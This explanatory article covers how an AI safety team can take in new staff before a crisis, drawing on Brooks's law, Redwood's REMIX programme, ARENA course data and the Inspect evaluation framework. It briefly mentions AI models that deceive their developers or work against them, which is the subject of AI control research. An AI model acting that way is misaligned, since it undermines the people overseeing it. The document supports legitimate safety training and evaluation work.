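# Preparing an AI safety team to take in new people quickly before a crisis

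## Why newcomers take time to become useful

AI safety teams study how AI systems can go wrong and how to prevent it. They test new models for dangerous abilities, look for signs that a model is deceiving the people who use or train it, and design safeguards. Some work inside AI companies, others in government institutes or nonprofits. Any of these teams may face a crunch, a short period in which it has to finish a lot of safety work before a developer builds or releases a powerful system. Extra people may well be available then, but they need teaching, and the only people who can teach them are already busy with the urgent work. A team's absorptive capacity is the number of new people it can make useful in a given time without stalling its own work. A team can try to raise this capacity in advance, for example by writing documentation, preparing training or building tools that newcomers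 can learn quickly.

Suppose a safety team of twelve at an AI company has twelve weeks left before a major release, and the company offers it six good software engineers from another department who have never worked on safety. The twelve are experts, meaning they already know the team's code, methods and open questions. Together they can work 144 expert-weeks before the release, where an expert-week is 40 hours of one expert's work. The six engineers would work 72 weeks between them, half as much again, but the team will get far less than 72 weeks of useful work out of them. It could even finish less work than if it had turned the offer down.

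### What absorptive capacity means

The phrase "absorptive capacity" comes from management research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used it for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, as it does for individual learners. Students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP, in part because they had a better grasp of the underlying concepts. By the same reasoning, a firm will struggle to judge whether a new technology matters, or to make use of it, if none of its engineers have worked on something similar.

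Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could only partly avoid the slow learning period by hiring people who already have the knowledge, because much of that knowledge is specific to the firm and so "cannot be bought and quickly integrated". They cited a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in, particularly staff working on products and processes. New staff often lack tacit knowledge, the things experts know but have not written down, such as why the team chose one design over another. Cohen and Levinthal held that people acquire this only through experience inside the firm, but they based this strong claim on an analysis of organisational routines and did not test whether anyone could write the knowledge down. If a team can write down even part of it, newcomers have less to learn through slow exposure.

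They also argued that absorptive capacity builds on itself. A firm that already has some can add more easily, while a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which they called lockout. One well-informed person bringing in outside knowledge is not enough, because colleagues need enough background to understand what that person tells them. These are reasons for a safety team to start early and to have several people who can teach newcomers.

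AI safety writers have applied the idea to staff rather than information. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for people entering the field, writes of the field's "ability to absorb talent". Capacity-building sounds similar but means something different. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a staff member at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025 to get more talented people working on preventing global catastrophes. Such funding brings people into the field, but it does much less to help a team of twelve make six newcomers useful by next month.

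### The parts of ramp-up

Ramp-up time is the time from a newcomer's arrival to useful independent work. For one of the six engineers, several overlapping things have to happen in that time.

A new engineer needs accounts, permissions, computing resources and a machine that can run the team's code. Setting these up is routine, but the engineer can do almost nothing until someone has done it.

The engineer also has to find out where in the code the team defines its experiments, which parts are safe to change, and which of three similar scripts is current. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed listed navigating a large production codebase and quickly understanding existing infrastructure among the skills candidates lack.

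Newcomers also have to learn unfamiliar methods. A software engineer knows how to test whether a program works, but testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack is a different kind of job. If an attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or the tester may have given it poor instructions. Telling these apart takes practice, and a mistake can make a dangerous model look harmless.

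Learning what matters is harder to pin down. The engineer needs to know which result would change the release decision and which ideas the team has already tried and dropped. In research, the skilled form of this is called research taste, the ability to spot promising directions, size a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS Research calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. AI tools may also make it more important. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects that newcomers without some minimum of safety context will soon have little to offer, because the job left for them would be managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could do.

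Finally, an expert has to check the newcomer's work. Someone who knows the team's shared code should read each pull request (a proposed change to that code) before the team accepts it, and experimental results need the same kind of review. AI tools can add to this work. MATS Research's interviewees reported that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it, leaving messy code that somebody has to rewrite. The six engineers in the example are not juniors, so their code is probably fine, but their results need closer checking because they are new to the methods that produced them.

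A team can arrange almost all access in advance, explain much of its code in writing, and teach its common methods through exercises. Knowledge of the team's priorities is mostly tacit, and in a crunch those priorities change from week to week, so a document about them written in January may mislead people by March. Automated tests can do some of the checking, but an expert still has to judge whether a surprising result is real.

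### Brooks's law

Software managers have long known a version of this problem as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In *The Mythical Man-Month*, which draws on his time managing IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, Brooks attributed the effect to training and communication. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. That learning can't be divided among several people, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. If each part of a job needs separate coordination with every other part, the communication effort grows as n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs among n people. Twelve people make 66 pairs and eighteen make 153. Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification, and it fails when workers can split a job without needing to talk to one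 another. In picking cotton, for example, twice as many people finish in half the time.

### The shortage of people who can teach

Experts have to train newcomers, and AI safety is short of experts. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and it names the scarcity of senior people who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. More funding does not remove this bottleneck, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, and an organisation that grows too fast risks overloading its senior researchers. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and promising candidates who would need some cannot get in. MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions from organisations it chose, and does not count how many interviewees held each view.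 It also found that some larger organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reaches much the same view, though it relies partly on the MATS Research interviews. It projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and it finds that research managers, who could supervise them, are particularly hard to recruit. Even in ordinary times, then, few people are available to teach the many newcomers.

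Experienced outsiders need less supervision, but people disagree about how much less. Several leaders of AI safety organisations think a competent senior professional can pick up enough context for most operations or management roles within weeks. Sceptics reply that this would take more one-to-one mentoring than anyone provides. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that fieldbuilders, who recruit and train others for the field, take much longer because they need a lot of tacit knowledge that they can't get from other fields or reading groups. Its author spent six months in full-time development with a mentor.

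Neither side has measured anything, and they are partly talking about different jobs. Cohen and Levinthal's account suggests why the answer would depend on the job. Someone hired to run payroll already knows nearly everything the job requires, whereas a fieldbuilder has to know the organisations, the people and the competing views of the problem. The six engineers fall somewhere in between, since they can program but lack most of the other knowledge they need. The sceptics' reply also implies that a team can often shorten a newcomer's ramp-up by spending more expert hours on it, but those hours are scarcest in a crisis.

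Sometimes the difficulty lies with the team, which will waste good newcomers if it has no idea what work to give them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 further interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to join the field. It describes an organisation that received 670 applications for a single post, yet also roles that stayed empty for months. One professional with about fifteen years in digital products said that organisations could not find any way to use their skills once they had arrived. The article deals mostly with applications and interviews, and it does not separate the professionals who had found work in the field from those still trying, so it is better evidence about hiring than about what happens afterwards.

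### When extra people pay off

The engineers reduce the team's output in their first weeks and increase it later, so they help the team of twelve only if there is enough time for the later gains to outweigh the early losses. A simple formula makes this condition precise.

Let N be the number of newcomers and T the number of weeks until the deadline. Each newcomer takes r weeks to ramp up and, to keep things simple, produces nothing usable until then. For the remaining T − r weeks each one works at a rate p, measured against an expert's output, so that p = 0.5 means half as productive. That gives p × (T − r) expert-weeks of work per newcomer. Against it stands the time that experts spend teaching and checking, h hours per newcomer, or h/40 expert-weeks. The gain G, in expert-weeks, is the difference multiplied by the number of newcomers:

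G = N × [p × (T − r) − h/40]

Setting G to zero and solving for T gives the break-even deadline:

T = r + h/(40p)

With less time than that, the team is better off refusing the offer. N cancels out of the expression, so before the break-even point, taking two engineers instead of six reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

Here is the example with N = 6, T = 12 and p = 0.5, for an unprepared team and a well-prepared one. All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for an AI safety team, although Microsoft and the appliance maker Beko have measured attempts to speed up onboarding.

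| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up time, r | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Expert hours per newcomer, h | 40 | 10 |
| Break-even deadline | 10 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Gain, G | 6 expert-weeks | 25.5 expert-weeks |

The unprepared team spends 6 expert-weeks on teaching and gets no useful work from the six engineers for eight weeks. After that, the engineers together do 3 expert-weeks of work per week, which makes up for the teaching time by the end of week ten and leaves a net gain of 6 expert-weeks by week twelve. That adds about 4% to the 144 expert-weeks the team had anyway, with a good deal of disruption, and the gain disappears if the release moves two weeks earlier. The prepared team adds about 18%. Even with only six weeks to go, it would still gain 7.5 expert-weeks, more than the unprepared team gains in twelve.

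Most of the difference between the prepared and unprepared teams comes from ramp-up time. Cutting ramp-up time (r) from 8 weeks to 3 adds 15 expert-weeks, and cutting the expert time spent on each engineer (h) from 40 hours to 10 adds 4.5. The result also depends heavily on the engineers' productivity relative to the experts (p), which is probably the hardest input to guess. If the engineers are a quarter as productive as the experts, the unprepared team gains nothing and the prepared team gains 12 expert-weeks.

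Brooks worked through a case in which the formula overestimates the gain from adding people. Three people have a four-month job, and the first month's work takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Assuming the newcomers are fully productive after training, the formula gives a gain of one person-month. Brooks concluded that the project would finish just as late as if nobody had been added. The gain disappears because redividing a three-person job among five people wastes some finished work, and because testing the assembled system takes longer.

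The formula has no term for either of these, nor for the communication that grows with the number of pairs. It also assumes that every newcomer is equally easy to employ, so doubling N doubles the gain. But, as Brooks pointed out, the number of people a project can use depends on how many independent pieces of work it contains, and a team with four such pieces has no work for a fifth or sixth engineer. Expert hours are not interchangeable either. The 240 hours of teaching in the unprepared case are a modest share of the team's total, but if only two of the twelve know the evaluation code well enough to explain it, each of them loses three weeks, perhaps the ones on which the release decision depends. An undetected error in a safety test could outweigh all the labour gained.

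The calculation also leaves out some benefits of adding newcomers. They usually do something useful before they are fully up to speed, and those who stay after the deadline keep producing, so a team with a second release coming might sensibly accept a small loss on the first. The difference of 19.5 expert-weeks between the two teams is a gross figure, because it doesn't subtract the time the prepared team spent lowering r and h before anyone arrived.

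## REMIX and ARENA: training prepared before people arrive

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a programme similar to what the team of twelve would need, called the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX). Redwood brought in a group of newcomers, set aside one week to teach them its methods, and then put them to work on its research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the calculations inside an AI model produce its outputs.

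In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) expected to accept 30 to 50 people and wanted each of them to stay for at least a month. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, two of Redwood's leaders, recalled in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that it had about 20 people in the middle of 2022, many of them interns or part-timers. The newcomers would probably outnumber the staff, whereas the team in the example has two experts for every newcomer.

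Redwood wanted research results and hoped to hire some of the participants. It also wanted practice in case someone one day needed to run a "huge collaborative alignment project" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Shlegeris, who co-wrote the announcement, guessed that the research alone would be worth the money and probably the organisers' time. He didn't fully trust that guess, because he thought it odd to expect a large group to make progress together, and he said that training people and learning to run big projects were part of the reason for the decision.

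### What Redwood had ready

Participants needed basic Python, some linear algebra and experience with a numerical library such as PyTorch. They needed no background in interpretability, and Redwood was particularly keen on people who had done experiments in another science, such as biology or economics. Anyone who did not understand transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, had to work through preparatory material that included building one, so some of the learning did not take up programme time.

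Redwood had also written a software library for interpretability experiments, which often involve changing a value inside a model while it runs and seeing what happens to the output. For example, a researcher might run a model on two sentences that differ by one word, then copy a single internal value from one run into the other. Nadeau and colleagues wrote that such experiments would be error-prone and painful with other tools. They considered having staff or contractors work full time on the library during the programme to fix problems as newcomers hit them.

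To ease the shortage of teachers, Redwood asked some participants to come early, learn the tools and research directions, and stay for about two months as team leaders who would help the others get started and give them research advice. Other early arrivals would try out the teaching materials. This takes few extra resources, but someone who learned the tools three weeks ago is much better at explaining how to run an experiment than whether it is worth running.

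Redwood Research told a prospective participant that its staff would direct the research by default, so newcomers did not need to bring ideas. This avoids leaving skilled people without work, but it takes staff time, which a written list of research problems could save. The work was also easy to divide, like picking cotton in Brooks's comparison and unlike writing an operating system. Small groups each tried to explain how a model performs a particular behaviour, mostly in the same small model, GPT-2-small, and one group seldom had to wait for another.

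### The first week

The newcomers spent their first five days working in pairs on exercises Redwood had prepared. On Monday they learned to use the library, for instance by reading and changing the output of a single attention head, one of the many small components that move information between words in a text.

On Tuesday they replicated known results about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "Potter". On Wednesday they studied induction heads in the same model with causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations.

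On Thursday the newcomers replicated some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on a small model trained only to judge whether a string of brackets balances. On Friday they replicated part of a recent Redwood study of a behaviour called indirect object identification. Given "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2-small predicts "Bob", and Redwood's researchers had found which attention heads are responsible.

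The order is sensible because each day adds one or two new things to what people learned the day before, and by Friday they are working on a result from the organisation's own research. Replication also suits a team with few teachers. The answer is already known, so a pair whose numbers come out differently can look for the mistake before asking anyone. They also see what a finished result looks like, which experts rarely write down. A safety team could do much the same with its last evaluation by giving newcomers the original model and code and asking them to reproduce the result.

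### Causal scrubbing and the cost of review

Before 2022, Redwood did not think it could spread interpretability research across many people. Nobody had a clear standard of evidence for explanations of a model's behaviour, so Redwood expected a large group to produce unreliable work until causal scrubbing changed its mind.

The method tests an explanation by changing things that, according to the explanation, should make no difference. Suppose a participant claims that one part of the bracket model only registers whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Then the order of the brackets should not matter to that part. When the model processes a string with equal numbers of each, you could replace the part's internal value with its value from any other such string, and the model should do as well as before. The algorithm makes many such swaps, covering everything that the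 explanation treats as irrelevant. If the model then gets much worse at its task, the explanation has left out something that matters.

The result can be expressed as a number. One simple version is

score = (S − R) / (M − R)

where M is the intact model's performance, S is its performance after the swaps, and R is its performance when the internal values come from strings chosen at random. If the intact model is right 90% of the time, the random version 50% and the swapped version 80%, the explanation scores 30/40, or 75%.

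Without a standard like this, a reviewer has to read each explanation, think of ways it could be wrong, and design experiments to check them. With 40 newcomers producing explanations at once, a handful of experts could not keep up. Redwood therefore planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that participants submitted for internal review, while letting them explore with any technique they liked. The newcomers would run the tests themselves, so many bad explanations would never reach an expert. In the formula from the previous section, this would reduce h, the expert hours that each newcomer uses.

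Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but can't confirm one, so an expert still has to look at the explanations that survive and decide whether they are interesting. Few kinds of safety work have even a partial check like this. For example, there is no equivalent algorithm for deciding why a model failed a cyberattack test, though a team could at least write down the checks that every result has to pass before review.

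### What became of REMIX

Redwood ran the programme, but there is very little public information about how it went. Redwood Research's page on REMIX dates the first run to the winter of 2022–23 and repeats the aims from the announcement, but gives no attendance figure, findings or hires. Nobody seems to have published how many people came, how soon they were doing useful research, or how much staff time they took up, which are the figures a safety team would most want. In spring 2023, ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, had three employees who had come to it through Redwood's various programmes and recruiting, but that count does not show how many, if any, came through REMIX.

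Redwood's leaders have said more about the research than about the training. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in late 2022 Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a range of explanations that people had proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. One of the explanations covered indirect object identification, the result that newcomers replicated on Friday. When a Redwood researcher scrubbed it, about half of the original effect survived in a looser version of the test and about a fifth in a stricter one. Meanwhile, Greenblatt had been studying how small models choose between "is" and "was", and had found many small rules with no simple description.

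Greenblatt said that he and his colleagues were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Shlegeris remembered pacing around the empty classroom during a week's break in the middle of the programme, in about December 2022, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. In the first half of 2023 Redwood turned to other problems, and both men now think it should probably not have worked on interpretability at all.

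This judgment is about the choice of research, and the teaching may have been excellent. But it points to a serious weakness in tying training closely to a team's current methods. Redwood advertised REMIX in late October, and its leaders had lost faith in the subject by about the end of the year. A safety team could easily change direction as fast during a crunch, and would then have people well trained for work it no longer wanted. The shared standard held up better than the curriculum, since Redwood learned from that same test that its explanations were weaker than it had thought.

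Outside critics argued in 2023 that many REMIX projects failed predictably because participants had too little research mentorship. They based this on private conversations, so it is hard to check, but it seems plausible because Redwood's preparation was uneven. Redwood had prepared thoroughly for teaching its tools and testing explanations, but participants still depended on a few staff, and on team leaders who had only just learned the subject, for help choosing a good question and noticing when to abandon it.

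In 2021 Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months, which Shlegeris now calls foolish. By late 2023, when it finished its first paper on AI control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its developers), it had four full-time staff. Shlegeris concluded that an organisation should work out what it wants to do before it hires many people.

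That first control paper took two or three people about four months. A follow-up took 16 or 17 months, partly because few people worked on it for much of that time. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also mentioned causes directly relevant to taking in newcomers. People came and went, and many had little experience. Shlegeris had built a poor first version of the experimental setting, the tasks and software in which the team tested its models, and this caused the researchers all kinds of problems until he and his colleagues improved it later in the project.

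The faster project also had untidy code. Greenblatt worked in very long notebooks whose parts he had to run in a particular order, and Shlegeris found them somewhat unapproachable. Greenblatt thinks that not caring much about the infrastructure helped him go quickly. He may well be right for a project with two or three people who hold most of it in their heads. But untidy code becomes a problem when a fourth and fifth person arrive, so a team that expects newcomers has to tidy up in advance, when its own members don't feel the need.

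### From MLAB to ARENA

The structure of REMIX's first week came from an earlier Redwood course, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which brought about 40 people to Berkeley in the winter of 2021–22 for three weeks of intensive machine learning. Shlegeris wanted to recreate a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19. He had most valued having other people in the room, because beginners often get stuck on something trivial and can work for hours at a stretch if somebody is there to help.

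When Redwood asked participants in the second MLAB how likely they were to recommend it, they gave it 9.2 out of 10. Shlegeris thinks that many, perhaps most, of the people who did MLAB now work on AI safety, though he accepts that plenty of them would have done so anyway. Redwood also recruited Greenblatt through the course, after he agreed to write some of the curriculum and help teach it.

The main public course of this kind today is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA). Its organizers describe it as a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp with a focus on AI safety. Like MLAB, it is full-time and in person, and participants work through prepared exercises in pairs while teaching assistants answer questions. It clearly draws on Redwood's research, since participants still study induction heads and indirect object identification, as the REMIX newcomers did. It is harder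 to establish how much of the teaching material comes from MLAB.

ARENA's eighth run took place in London in May and June 2026. The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks, and the second covers transformers and interpretability. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, including the method developers use to make language models follow human preferences. In the fourth week, participants design and build evaluations of language models, partly with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's shared evaluation software. They spend the last week on a project and on their careers.

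### What ARENA's figures can tell a safety team

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, which 26 people finished. It asked them to rate their skills out of ten before and after the run, and to estimate how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own.

| Week's topic | Average self-rating before | Average self-rating after | Estimated self-study time |
|---|---|---|---|
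| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks of self-study to match four weeks of teaching. In the previous run, the total was almost the same, at 9.4 weeks. If these estimates are right, a good course more than halves the time people need to learn the general methods.

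These measurements are weak, though, because nobody tested the participants' skills at the end or compared them with similar people who had studied alone. The participants enjoyed the course, rating it 8.8 out of 10, which probably inclined them to think they would have struggled without it. ARENA did ask them whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, and a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves. One participant said that the course had not taught the material much faster than self-study would have, and that its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. Engineers whom a company has transferred to urgent work should need that structure and motivation less.

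A week of teaching on reinforcement learning replaces an estimated three-plus weeks of study, while a week on evaluations replaces only 1.3. Participants felt they could have learned much of the evaluation material on their own. They also found its exercises less polished, with less feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. They could learn the software alone but were less sure of their judgement, which is what a safety team most needs in a crisis.

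The estimate for interpretability has fallen from 3.5 weeks in the sixth run to 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. The cause could be better AI tutors, a different mix of participants, or chance, as each group had fewer than thirty people. Participants may also have learned less, which would lead them to estimate that they could have learned it sooner. Several in the eighth run found the week too intense and reported that they or others had got only about halfway through the exercises. About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed.

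The effect on jobs is modest so far. Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had their offers before the course started. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because they were at ARENA. Most of the rest were applying or planned to. Eight had come to the course from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

Selection also matters. About one in 22 applicants took part in ARENA, after a coding test and interviews, and the program chose people who already wanted to work in the field. The six engineers in the example are competent programmers, but their employer picked them because they were available. They may learn more slowly than ARENA's 26 participants, or faster if they have more professional experience. Only four of the 26 had worked as software engineers for over a year.

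### Keeping a course up to date

AI safety courses go out of date quickly. After its seventh run, in January and February 2026, ARENA wrote that techniques at the forefront of the field can become obsolete within months. It had just finished its largest expansion of material so far. Its founder, Callum McDougall, had written a new chapter with five sets of exercises, each taking one to two days, on topics such as why models become misaligned and how to interpret models that reason at length before answering. ARENA also added material on newer interpretability methods, training models with rewards that a program can check automatically, and AI control. It moved everything to a new website where anyone can study it, and it hoped to hire a full-time content developer during 2026.

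By the end of the next run, participants were already asking for more, most often for teaching on red teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge), working with coding agents, and AI control in greater depth. One participant wondered whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability, given where the industry's priorities were heading. Some of the new exercise sets took longer than the day ARENA had allowed for them.

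A full-time content developer spends nearly 50 expert-weeks a year, about a third of the expert time that the team of twelve has for its whole crunch. No team of that size could spare that much time for its own training. A five-day course on one team's code would need much less upkeep, but the team would have to update it every time it changed its tools, and people tend to put off such work when they don't expect newcomers.

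### General courses and team-specific courses

ARENA increases the number of people a team could hire. It teaches methods that many organisations use, and the hiring team's experts spend almost no time on it beyond the occasional guest talk. Someone who took the course two years before a crisis will still have most of the benefit. But the course can't teach them a particular team's code or priorities.

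It is also slow. Applications for the eighth run opened on 24 February 2026, and the course ended more than 17 weeks later, on 26 June. The team of twelve has only twelve weeks. Even if it could send its six engineers on a five-week course immediately, and they needed only three more weeks to learn the team's own systems, they would start useful work after eight weeks, no sooner than in the unprepared team.

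REMIX's first week was designed to shorten ramp-up time. The newcomers learned Redwood's own library, results and standard of evidence, then used all of them in the weeks that followed. Redwood also moved faster, publishing the call for applications about five weeks before most participants were due to start. But the team's own experts have to build such a course and usually teach it, and the course loses value if the team changes direction, as Redwood did.

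The earlier formula gives a rough idea of when a team-specific course is worthwhile. On the same assumptions, shortening the six engineers' ramp-up by a week saves 3 expert-weeks. If two experts spend a full week teaching the course, that takes 2 expert-weeks, so the teaching saves expert time overall once it shortens each engineer's ramp-up by more than about five calendar days. Writing the course takes more expert time. If it takes 6 expert-weeks, a figure chosen only for illustration, the course has to save each engineer 2.7 weeks to make up for the total time if it is taught to one group of six, or 1.7 weeks if it is taught to two successive groups. A team that doubts newcomers will arrive should therefore be wary of building much, unless new permanent hires can use the course in the meantime.

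Redwood combined the two kinds by sending preparatory material to anyone who did not know transformers and keeping its own week for its own methods. A safety team could now do this with less work, because ARENA's exercises are public. The six engineers could work through the evaluation material alone. By ARENA's estimates, this would take each of them a day or two longer than a taught week, but an expert would not have to teach it. The expert could then spend a few hours on what ARENA's participants found hardest, going through evaluations the team has already run and explaining which results it trusted and why.

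## Inspect: one shared tool for running AI evaluations

REMIX's newcomers spent their first Monday learning a software library that Redwood wrote, and they would have had to start again on a team with different tools. If many organisations used the same software, some newcomers would already know it, and the rest could learn it beforehand from public material. AI safety has come closest to this with Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, created Inspect.

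### Why the institute released it, and who uses it

Before Inspect, most organisations wrote their own code to test models. The UK AI Security Institute complained that this led to duplicated work, little peer review and fewer evaluations than people wanted. It released Inspect in spring 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called for a "shared, accessible approach to evaluations" and hoped other institutes, research organisations and universities would build on the tool.

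Several organisations have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial and explains why in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR (2026) reported in January that it had moved its evaluations to Inspect from Vivaria, a tool it built in 2023, and its *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects. A funding proposal by Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the organisations that use evaluations written for Inspect. Academics use it too, for example in *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests.

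The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by June 2026. The institute says companies use Inspect but names none of the large AI developers. A team inside one of those developers, like the team of twelve, may well have to use its employer's own tool.

### A small evaluation, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a program that tests whether a model gives sound cybersecurity advice. It has fewer than thirty lines and combines three parts.

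The dataset is a table of questions and target answers. One question is how to store passwords securely, and its target answer includes strong hashing algorithms with salt (a way of scrambling passwords so that a thief can't easily recover them).

The solver gets an answer from the model. Here it prompts the model to act as a security expert and reply in a few words, then sends the question and collects the reply.

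The scorer uses a model to judge whether the reply agrees with the target, because a correct answer could use quite different words and matching text would not work. The model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader, which a newcomer could easily overlook.

One typed command runs the evaluation on a chosen model. Inspect then prints a summary and saves a log, which the user can open in a browser to read individual questions, replies and grades. Another command turns the logs into a table with one row per question for statistical analysis.

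Harder tests keep the same structure. In a "capture the flag" evaluation, a standard computer security exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a Linux machine. The tutorial's version replaces the simple solver with an agent, a program that lets the model run commands, look at the results and try again. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. It has three attempts and at most 30 messages, and the scorer checks whether its answer contains the hidden text.

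Inspect also works with scanners, which use a model to read saved transcripts and flag problems such as refusals. This helps distinguish a model that can't carry out an attack from one that refused to try, a difficulty discussed in the first section.

### What a newcomer can skip

Suppose the company lent the team of twelve an engineer from another group that uses Inspect. The engineer could open one of the team's evaluations and quickly find the questions, the instructions to the model and the grading rule. The engineer would also know how to try an evaluation on ten questions before paying for a full run, switch to another company's model, resume an interrupted run and read the log. With a private framework, someone would have to explain all this or write it down.

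The six engineers in the original example have never used Inspect, so they gain less. They can still learn it from the tutorial and ARENA's exercises, and copy from Inspect's public examples. Michael Schmatz, who works at the institute, said in a statement for Arcadia Impact that the examples make it easier to write new evaluations, especially for people new to Inspect.

Newcomers have to learn more than Inspect. The institute's Engineering Playbook, a guide to its methods and infrastructure, divides the work into five layers (Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale), and Inspect mainly supplies the first. For the other four, a team needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to control and record calls to model providers, machines and data for its researchers, and enough computing power to host large models. Each organisation arranges these differently. METR, for instance, has built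 its own cloud platform on top of Inspect, so someone who knows Inspect still has to learn that platform. Newcomers also need accounts and permissions, which no shared tool can provide.

The team's most important test questions will probably be private too, because public ones may have been in a model's training data, which could inflate its score. Newcomers also can't learn from Inspect which dangers to test for or which results should delay a release.

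A team can write down some of the judgement about results, though. ARENA's participants wanted clearer guidance on statistical significance, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes simple methods for it. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. If you treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error of the 10-point difference is √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.07, or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −4 to 24 points, so the models might be equally good.

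But both models answered the same questions, so you can compare them question by question. If A got every question right that B did, plus ten more, the difference is 1 on ten questions and 0 on the other ninety, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 3 points and an interval from about 4 to 16, which is good evidence that A did better. A newcomer can do this calculation without asking an expert, but an expert still has to decide whether a 10-point difference matters for the release.

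### The Inspect Evals collection

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Jay Bailey, who leads its technical work, has pointed out that it is a separate project with its own maintainers. Abbas and colleagues counted more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025, and by May 2026 Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gave a total of over 120, containing more than 200 tasks. The evaluations cover coding, cybersecurity, reasoning and whether a model's safeguards hold up, among other subjects.

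Arcadia Impact reports that, besides measuring models, some researchers use the collection's tests to check that they have configured a new model correctly or to sense-check a surprising result. Checking the set-up would suit a newcomer in the first week, since earlier scores give a rough idea of the right answer, as with the replications at REMIX.

Volunteers wrote many of the evaluations in five-week cohorts, with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. After an onboarding week, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, scoring and verification. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began and the draft code later. This is perhaps the closest the field has to a public example of strangers producing shared safety code within weeks, but Abbas and colleagues gave no figures for how many volunteers finished or how much of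 the managers' time they used.

Every evaluation also had to pass automated tests. Reviewers read logs to make sure that faulty tools had not caused a model to fail. Contributors then ran a leading model and compared its score with the published one. If the scores differed by more than 5%, they had to investigate. They often found that the original paper had left out settings such as the exact model version.

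Running a whole evaluation can be expensive, so many contributors tested a random sample, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. On a sample of 100 questions, a model whose true score is 50% will, by chance, score more than five percentage points above or below that about a third of the time. So the check would often flag a correct evaluation as faulty, and might miss a faulty one.

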